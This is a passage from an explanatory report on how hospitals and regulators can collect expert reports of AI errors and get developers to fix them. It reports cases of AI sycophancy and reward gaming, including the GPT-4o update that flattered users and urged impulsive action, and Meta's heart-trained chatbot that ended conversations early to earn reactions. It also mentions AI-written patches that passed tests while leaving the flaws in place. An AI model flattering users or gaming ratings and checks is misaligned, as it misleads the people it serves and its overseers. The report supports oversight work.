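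The system received about 400 reports a month at first and now usually gets more than 10,000. Nobody knows how much of that growth the immunity caused, because air traffic has also grown, pilots can now file online, and airlines can forward reports from their own schemes. Reports fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic reduced air traffic. The system has lasted for half a century, and in 2021 the FAA said that NASA had never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

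The immunity rewards people for quickly reporting their own honest mistakes. They can exploit it by filing whenever they fear trouble, and *Secret is safe*, from the US pilots' association AOPA, acknowledges that some people report to get immunity rather than purely out of concern for safety. This does little damage, because a self-interested report about a confusing runway sign still describes the sign, but it probably skews the collection towards events for which a pilot could lose her certificate. The five-year condition limits repeat use, since a violation on her record can disqualify her from immunity next time.

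A hospital could copy much of this by promising not to discipline a doctor who reports within ten days that she signed a note containing an AI error or used a chatbot the hospital hadn't approved. The promise would exclude deliberate breaches and apply only once in five years, so that nobody could keep using unapproved tools and escape discipline by reporting it each time. However, the FAA's promise works because the FAA itself would otherwise punish the pilot. A hospital can't stop a medical board from disciplining the doctor or a patient's lawyer from using her report. Medical boards and bar associations would have to make their own promises, and only legislators could protect the reports from use in court.

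Removing names encourages people to be frank, but it also lets them accuse a colleague or a rival's product without consequences. The phone call helps guard against this if it happens before the name is removed. The caller should be independent. NASA employs retired controllers and mechanics, and active and retired pilots, and bars its analysts from ongoing jobs with the FAA or the airlines. A vendor's own staff could talk a doctor out of her complaint, or lead her towards "I may have spoken unclearly".

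In a small hospital with one rheumatologist, removing the name from a report may not hide who wrote it. Aviation reports replace the airport's name with "ZZZ", and a public summary of an AI error could similarly omit the hospital and the specialty. The administrator would still want to know if 15 reports came from one person. An independent office can give each reporter a random code and keep the key, though anyone who obtained the key could identify every reporter. This protects reporters less than NASA's system does, and doctors should be told that before they report.

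### Safe harbours for people who test AI

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre and co-authors, proposes a common reporting form, broad programmes run by developers for disclosing flaws, and legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules. This protection, called a safe harbour, is a promise not to punish or sue people who report in good faith. The idea comes from software security. Without a safe harbour, a researcher who deliberately provokes dangerous answers may be breaking the developer's terms of use, and could lose her account or receive a lawyer's letter even though her work makes the product safer.

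A safe harbour rewards careful testing and prompt disclosure. Someone who misused a model could try to claim its protection afterwards by calling the misuse research. The rules can make that harder by requiring testers to report promptly, take no more data than they need to demonstrate the problem, and leave other people's accounts alone. Developers can also abuse a safe harbour by protecting only tests they have approved or by requiring testers to stay silent. Its terms should therefore specify when the tester may publish if the developer does nothing.

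A developer's safe harbour would do little for most domain experts. A doctor who finds an error in ordinary use has usually not broken the developer's terms, and she worries instead about her employer, her regulator and her patient's lawyer. The vendor's contract with her hospital could still restrict reporting, so before buying, the hospital can insist on a clause that lets staff report any error to a named outside body. The clause should let them include the wrong output once they have removed the patient's details. The vendor may want advance notice, which is reasonable if the clause sets a short limit, such as 14 days.

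### Bounties, fees and credit

Bug bounties rarely cover ordinary factual errors. The developers' programmes that Longpre and colleagues surveyed are for vulnerabilities. A lawyer who finds an overruled case cited in an AI-generated memo hasn't found a vulnerability, so she probably can't expect a payment. An administrator therefore can't assume that existing bounties will bring in reports from doctors and lawyers.

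Extending bounties to factual errors would create a new problem, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a chatbot answers a legal question wrongly once in 1,000 attempts. Somebody who asks it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one wrong answer, and a script can do this overnight. The resulting report would be true, but paying for it would mostly reward persistence. A bounty also gives people reasons to exaggerate severity and split one flaw into five reports, and it can attract many AI-written reports, as the curl project found. The developer could require claimants to state the number of attempts and pay more for frequent errors, but somebody would have to repeat the test because claimants could misstate that number.

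Paying specialists for their time is safer. If a hospital pays clinicians $150 an hour to audit the random sample of 400 notes, the audit costs about $10,000, and the clinicians earn the same however many errors they find. This rewards careful reading only if somebody checks the work, because a tired reviewer could mark every note as correct without reading it. The administrator can add a few drafts with known errors and see who finds them. The vendor could cover the cost by lowering its licence fee, while the hospital chooses the reviewers.

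This also answers the fair complaint that reporting is unpaid work for a rich company, at least for audits. A doctor who documents an error is doing quality control that the vendor would otherwise have to buy. But in the review by García-Abeijon and colleagues, wanting payment was a less common reason for not reporting than ignorance or lack of time. Paying for each spontaneous report would probably bring in more reports, but it wouldn't reach the larger group who don't know that the error is reportable.

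Public credit costs less. Security researchers build careers on published findings, and a leaderboard can encourage volunteers, as the AI Incident Database's does. But a leaderboard that counts submissions rewards people for sending many trivial ones. Credit can also delay reports. Two of the 65 drug-reporting studies found health professionals who held cases back so they could publish them. A medical society could avoid both problems by giving continuing-education credit for confirmed reports sent within a week, up to an annual limit. Professional societies shouldn't publish reporters' names without their consent, because a lawyer's name beside an invented case might identify her client.

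### Duties and training

Rey and colleagues' French result suggests that making reporting compulsory may not solve the problem. French doctors were already required to report, but they still left out about 94% of the cases. The study had no comparison group, so they might have reported even fewer without the requirement. But a requirement is hard to enforce when only the person who failed to report the error knows about it.

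A duty to report gives experts an incentive to show that they complied, which a doctor can do by writing "AI error, corrected". That report is useless to an investigator. Gailmard and colleagues expect much the same of companies when a mandate ignores their incentives. A professional body could still reasonably require reports of AI errors that reached a patient or a court. Those errors are few enough to describe properly, and other people may know about them. The duty would also help a junior lawyer whose firm would prefer that she not report an error, because she could say that she had to.

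Training has better evidence behind it. *Educational interventions in pharmacovigilance* pooled five randomised trials and found that the odds of reporting were 4.7 times as high among trained health professionals. Workshops had the largest effect, with odds 6.3 times as high. The estimate for telephone training was 2.6 times, but the result was also consistent with no effect. The trials varied so much that a hospital shouldn't expect any particular increase.

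The effect also fades. In *Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting*, one medical centre received posters, lectures, online courses and reminders, while two others received nothing. During the campaign, reporting at the first centre was 74 times as high as at the others, though the interval was wide (21 to 260). Reporting then declined gradually. A hospital that introduces an AI scribe with a single training day should expect a similar decline. It would do better with a ten-minute session every few months that shows recent errors from its own notes. It should avoid quotas, because a department required to file ten reports a month can meet the target by reporting trivial errors such as misplaced commas.

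### Telling reporters what changed

Replying to reports is the cheapest remedy on this list and probably the most neglected. The evidence that it works is mostly indirect. Health professionals say that getting no reply discourages them, and the Ugandan interviews include accounts of people who stopped reporting, but neither shows how many would have continued with a reply.

Aviation has a version of this problem, because NASA no longer has the pilot's name by the time an airport acts on her report. NASA also can't order fixes, so it sends alerts to organisations that can act. It has sent about 8,150 so far from 2.3 million reports, or one for every 280. After a 2023 alert, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted X on the pavement that pilots might not recognise in bad weather, and move it closer to the runway edge. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter about what pilots have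 reported, which gets over 1.5 million reads a year. Through it, even pilots whose own reports led to no action can see that somebody reads the reports.

A hospital can do both. A doctor who gets a report number can look up the outcome without leaving her name, and a one-page monthly summary can reach the colleagues who have never reported. She should hear three times: when the report arrives, when a reviewer has checked it, and when the vendor has acted or refused. For the missing tapering schedule, the second message might read:

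> We compared your draft with the recording and confirmed that the steps were missing. Four other doctors have reported the same error. Until the vendor fixes it, please type tapering schedules by hand. We'll write again by 15 January, even if nothing has changed.

That tells her that the error counted, that she wasn't alone and what to do next. A rejection should be just as specific, such as "The field needs a manual trigger," so that she learns something from it. A reply like "closed, working as designed" mainly discourages her from reporting again.

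Good replies reward people for sending reports that somebody can act on, because those reports get the most interesting answers. However, the recipients of reports can game replies more easily than the reporters can. A vendor that promises a reply within two days can send an automatic thank-you, and one that counts closed cases can write "fixed" without changing anything. The administrator should therefore count only replies that state a finding or a decision, and phone a few reporters each quarter to ask whether the error has come back.

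## Getting developers to fix what reports show

Once a hospital confirms that its AI scribe drops tapering schedules, it can warn its doctors the same day. The warning doesn't fix the scribe, and it will become less effective as people forget it and new staff arrive, but it protects patients while the vendor looks for the cause. The right fix depends on what the vendor finds.

### Choosing a remedy

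| Remedy | When it fits | Likely time | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn users | They can avoid or correct the error themselves | Hours | People forget |
| Change instructions or settings | The error depends on a template, a length limit or the product's instructions to the model | Hours to days | The change can affect every other note |
| Roll back to the previous version | The error began with an update, and the old version still runs | About a day | Old faults return |
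| Repair the surrounding software | The model works but receives the wrong input | Days to weeks | Engineers have to find the fault first |
| Retrain the model | The error persists under different settings | Weeks to months | Training can change unrelated behaviour |

These times are approximate. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to roll back GPT-4o in April 2025, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Anthropic took 15 days to fix the bug that made Claude Code forgetful. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so a correction that missed one update might be delayed two months until the next. A scribe vendor that rents its model from another company may not be able to retrain the model, and would have to change the model's instructions or switch models.

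Whichever remedy the vendor chooses, it should also turn the report into a regression test and run that test before every later release to check whether the error has come back. For the tapering error, the test could be a fictional consultation in which the doctor dictates a schedule. The draft passes if it contains the starting dose, the size of each reduction and the interval between reductions. The vendor needs perhaps twenty versions with different drugs, voices and interruptions, or it may fix the error only for prednisone. The hospital should withhold a few more versions from the vendor, because a vendor that trains on all the test cases can pass them without fixing the wider problem.

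The test cases should include some where the correct draft has no schedule. If the vendor tells the model always to write out tapering steps in full, the scribe might invent steps for a doctor who said she would decide next week, or record a schedule that she had taken back. Similarly, *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that making a model less inclined to agree with users can also make it worse at accepting valid corrections.

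Software repairs written by AI need the same care. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two leading models of mid-2026 repair six serious security flaws. Few repairs blocked every known line of attack without changing how the program behaved. Some passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. The flaws were unusually complex, and newer models have come out since, but a vendor that lets an AI agent repair its scribe should still have an engineer look for the underlying cause.

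After the release, the hospital has to check that the error no longer appears in real notes. A month without reports is weak evidence of this, because a hospital that normally receives two reports of the error a month has a 14% chance of receiving none even if nothing has changed. The warning also lowers the number of reports, because doctors who now type schedules by hand have no reason to report missing ones.

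It is better to search the transcripts and count the schedules that lack the steps. If 30 of 200 schedules lacked them before the repair and none of 200 did afterwards, the true rate is now probably below 1.5%. The hospital should repeat the count after the next update.

### The GPT-4o flattery episode

OpenAI shapes a model's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and popular with users, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The update also included fresher data and changed how the model used memory.

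Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (a tendency to flatter users and agree with them). The new model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The model mostly did well in OpenAI's checks before release, including the standard test sets. The safety tests focused on harm that a malicious user could do. No release test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and researchers were studying related problems. OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. The users who got the update seemed to like it.

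Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch said the update's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh their unease against the favourable numbers, and it launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI made no announcement because it expected the change to be subtle. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had shown that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. This quickly removed much of the harm. OpenAI began a full rollback on Monday and finished about 24 hours later.

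The trial with users was unlikely to catch this problem. One of its measures was the share of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn better ratings, so a flattering model should do well on it. The experts were judging whether the model behaved as OpenAI wanted, which made their complaint more useful than the trial's numbers, even though it was vague.

OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good, to test for sycophancy before each release, to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce even small updates and their known limitations. Its account is candid, but OpenAI published it within a week and called it an early assessment. It doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes. It also doesn't include how often expert testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out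 to be fine, which OpenAI would need to know before deciding how much unease should stop a launch.

### Using feedback as evidence or as a target

A developer can respond to a thumbs-down by having someone read the conversation and work out what went wrong, or by training the model to get fewer thumbs-downs. With the second approach, nobody has to understand the complaint, and the model learns whatever reduces the number of complaints. An AI scribe trained this way might learn to write "taper according to the agreed schedule", which sounds more complete than "taper as discussed" but contains no more information. If fewer doctors then noticed that the schedule was missing, the vendor's figures would improve while the notes stayed as dangerous as before.

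*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a large experiment of this kind at Meta. The company trained a model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages would get a heart, or "Love", reaction, which people leave on about 0.1% of messages. The model's predictions closely matched what users did, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. Meta then used the predictions as a reward in training and compared three versions on at least a million prompts each.

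| Weight on hearts in training | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The most heavily trained version began saying goodbye to people who hadn't finished. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The predictor was also poor at telling true answers from false ones, so it is badly suited to training a model on anything a doctor would report. Han and colleagues describe helpfulness as maintained in their summary, but that fits the milder version much better than the one that gained 28%.

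Newer research suggests that people's preferences only partly explain flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to examine three collections of human choices between AI answers. In one, Chatbot Arena, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%. Much of that preference was reasonable, because the user was right. But when users made moral or personal claims that the grader considered invalid, the gap widened to 23 percentage points. In a collection from annotators in five countries, the gap was slightly negative. The results therefore depend on who rates the answers and what they are asked to judge.

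Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a larger effect from placing a profile of the user just before the question, which raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points across 14 models. A developer investigating reports of flattery should therefore test the memory feature as well as the training data. OpenAI also suspected that memory contributed in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

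Feedback is much more useful when it describes the problem. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) asked models to improve faulty answers from real conversations, with and without the user's complaint. A larger model resolved the problem in 70% of cases without the complaint and 89% with it. For a smaller model, the figures were 26% and 53%.

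The researchers then took the cases in which only the version written with the complaint had solved the problem, and asked an AI judge which answer was better. For the larger model, the judge chose the corrected answer only 34% of the time. This result from real conversations is weak evidence, because another AI model decided whether each problem had been solved, and it agreed only weakly with a human. Agreement was good in a second experiment, in which the researchers planted the errors themselves, for example by deleting an essential detail. The judge still did not choose the larger model's corrected answer in 45% of those cases. An engineer who has repaired the tapering error should therefore check whether the note includes the steps, because a model asked which of two notes is better may choose a smoother one that omits them.

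Learning directly from what users type is less reliable. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found that the content of users' complaints improved answers to short questions but not to longer, more complex ones. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a model mistook about half of a set of polite complaints and sarcastic remarks for approval. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) reports better results from training on users' follow-up messages. Its method handled irrelevant messages well, but it can't distinguish honest corrections from hostile ones.

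A confirmed expert report avoids most of these problems because a reviewer has checked the error and the expert has supplied the right answer. The vendor can train the model on that answer and should then judge the result by the regression test and the count of missing schedules, not by thumbs ratings.

### What developers gain and lose by fixing errors

A vendor that fixes its AI scribe keeps its customers and learns of dangerous faults before patients sue over them. These benefits are largest when many customers notice the error. An error confined to one specialty may affect only one clinic in fifty, and fixing it takes engineers away from features that every buyer wants.

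Publicity also discourages openness. If one vendor publishes 40 confirmed errors and its rival publishes none, a hospital may choose the rival, even if the rival has never looked for errors. A vendor may also avoid keeping records for fear that a patient's lawyer will demand them. But once a report exists, a vendor whose records show a repair within a week will look far better in court than one whose records show no response for six months.

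Company filings suggest that developers rarely volunteer information about specific incidents. Companies listed on US stock markets must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) matched 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database to 21 such companies and searched the companies' filings from the 12 months after each incident. The companies identified the incident in only four cases, or 1.3%. In three more, they mentioned a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit, without properly describing the incident. For 278 of the others, they wrote about AI risks in general terms, and the text matched both the technology and the kind of harm in only 84 of these.

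The incidents that seemed to be missing had probably not been disclosed. The researchers read every relevant filing for 40 of them and found no disclosure they had overlooked. The incidents that companies did disclose to investors usually involved large sums or formal proceedings, such as losses of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car business.

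This shows that the duty to inform investors puts almost no pressure on a developer to fix an error that costs it little, such as a missing tapering schedule, which costs the vendor almost nothing until somebody sues. It doesn't show that the companies broke the law or hid anything. Most of the incidents were too small to matter to investors in a company the size of Alphabet, which had 86 of them.

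A larger study, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar result. Companies had themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents it examined (1.7%). In its examples of companies that acted, the pressure came from regulators, courts or the press. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023, and Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. These are well-known cases, though, and would not include repairs that companies make quietly.

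### When nobody has time to make the repair

Anthropic's public ledger of software flaws shows a different obstacle. The company uses its models to find security flaws in open-source software, but the software's maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to fix them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, who had acknowledged 3,635. As far as the company knew, maintainers had released fixes for 629, or about 12% of those reported.

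*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from the security company VulnCheck, counts 217 repairs, compared with Anthropic's 629. Only 15 of the 217 came after early September, while Anthropic's models found nearly 12,000 more possible flaws. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that VulnCheck counted only ledger entries marked "fixed", whereas Anthropic counted every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair. Comparing the 15 repairs with the 12,000 findings is also unfair to the maintainers, because most of the findings hadn't reached them.

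Even the higher figure leaves a large gap, only part of which is due to recent reports. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws, according to the security project Openwall (2026). If all 629 repairs were of those flaws, maintainers would have repaired 39% of them in over five months. The true share is probably lower, although Anthropic has since withdrawn some reports or marked them as duplicates.

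Companies with paid staff seem to fix flaws faster. Anthropic says one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches. But nobody has published how many flaws such companies found, so the share they have fixed is unknown.

Checking reports carefully before sending them may also help. By early November, curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, according to VulnCheck. KIberblick, which runs a small scanning project and verifies each flaw before reporting it, says maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported across 15 projects. KIberblick's figures are self-reported, but they fit the common-sense view that a vendor will do more with ten confirmed reports than with 500 raw comments.

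### Ways to put pressure on developers

Security researchers often set a deadline for publishing the flaws they find. Anthropic's policy refers to a 90-day window, a 45-day wait after a repair, and 14-day extensions, according to VulnCheck. The administrator of a reporting scheme could likewise publish each vendor's response times and, after 90 days, every confirmed serious error, whether or not the vendor had repaired it. Publishing a security flaw early can help attackers, but they can't exploit an error like a missing tapering schedule, so the administrator can warn doctors at once and use the deadline only for reporting what the vendor did.

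Allmendinger and colleagues cite two encouraging precedents. Injuries at US mines fell after mining companies had to include their safety records in financial filings, and AI companies reduced differences in their systems' error rates between groups of people after an independent audit made the differences public. The main objection is that a deadline encourages vendors to make quick repairs rather than good ones. A vendor might add one line of instructions on day 89 and declare the error fixed. Publishing repair times also makes a vendor with diligent reporters look slow.

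An outside administrator can decide whether an error has been fixed, so the vendor doesn't judge its own repairs. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* recommends sending incident reports to an independent body, such as a government agency or a professional association. This body can't fix the error, but a medical society, for example, can advise thousands of doctors to switch off a feature until the vendor cooperates.

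A hospital can get firmer promises by writing them into the contract before it buys. For an AI scribe, it could ask for:

- two weeks' notice of any change to the model or its instructions
- the right to stay on the previous version for 60 days
- a temporary remedy for a confirmed serious error within five working days, and a decision on a permanent one within 30
- a run of the hospital's own regression tests before each update
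- a reduction in the fee when the vendor misses a deadline

A small clinic has little power to insist on these contract terms, and the vendor may not control the model it rents. Hospitals could negotiate together, which would also spare the vendor from handling different terms for each one. Linking the fee to confirmed errors gives the vendor a reason to dispute every confirmation, so the contract should name an outside reviewer. Even with these problems, contracts look like the most useful way to get developers to act on ordinary expert reports, because they can cover errors that harm nobody and don't require a new law.

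Regulators are better placed to deal with severe failures. GovAI recommends that they require developers to write plans for fixing the failures that incidents reveal, and then check that the developers carried them out. It also recommends rules on what data developers must keep, and independent investigations of the most serious incidents and near misses. These proposals concern the most advanced AI developers, and few reports from doctors would fall under them. Heavy penalties could also make developers less willing to look for errors, so GovAI suggests testing safe harbours for early and candid reports.

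Securities regulators could also ask for more. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, OReilly and colleagues (2025) propose adding AI risks to existing company filings, and point to a 2023 rule that requires companies to report important cyber incidents within four days. But after US regulators issued guidance on cyber risk in 2011, companies began to mention the risk regardless of how exposed they were, according to research that Allmendinger and colleagues cite, so investors learned less from the warnings. A vendor could similarly add a paragraph about "possible inaccuracies" without fixing any errors.

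### How an outsider can judge a reporting system

A hospital choosing between two scribes, or a journalist comparing them, could ask each vendor or administrator for the same few figures.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first report to warning | Days until users hear of a confirmed serious error | A vendor can warn about everything, and users stop reading |
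| Time from first report to fix | Median for all confirmed errors, including those still open | A vendor can call a partial repair a fix |
| Share of reports answered | Reports that received a finding or decision within 14 days | Quick rejections count as answers |
| Share fixed within 90 days | Confirmed errors at least 90 days old that an outsider agrees are fixed | Easy repairs can hide one dangerous error that remains |
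| Share that come back | Fixed errors that recur within six months | Nobody finds a recurrence without looking |
| Share of errors reported | An estimate from an audit of a random sample | Small audits give rough answers |

Leaving open cases out of the median time to fix can make a slow vendor look fast. Suppose a vendor has ten confirmed errors. It fixed four, after 5, 8, 12 and 20 days, and the other six have been open for more than 100 days. The median is 10 days for the four fixed errors but more than 100 days for all ten.

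The time to a fix also depends on when counting starts. By OpenAI's dates, five days passed from the start of the GPT-4o rollout to the end of the rollback, whereas Dai and colleagues put the whole episode at about a week. Vendors may prefer to start counting when they confirm an error, which leaves out any weeks the report sat unread. An outsider should ask for both the date of the report and the date the vendor confirmed the error.

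Anthropic's ledger is a good model for publishing such figures. *About this dashboard* (2026) defines each term, and the company marks withdrawn entries instead of deleting them. When three totals fell in November, Anthropic explained that many of the reported flaws had turned out to be duplicates. Without that explanation, readers might have suspected the company of hiding reports.

With the vendor's agreement, an outsider such as a medical society could also test the reporting process directly. It could ask ten doctors to report known errors in fictional consultations, at times the vendor doesn't know in advance, and record how many reports get a useful answer and how many lead to a repair. This would catch a vendor that answers every report within a day but changes nothing. It would also show whether doctors can find the reporting channel, which matters because a vendor that receives only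 a dozen reports a year can easily answer them all.
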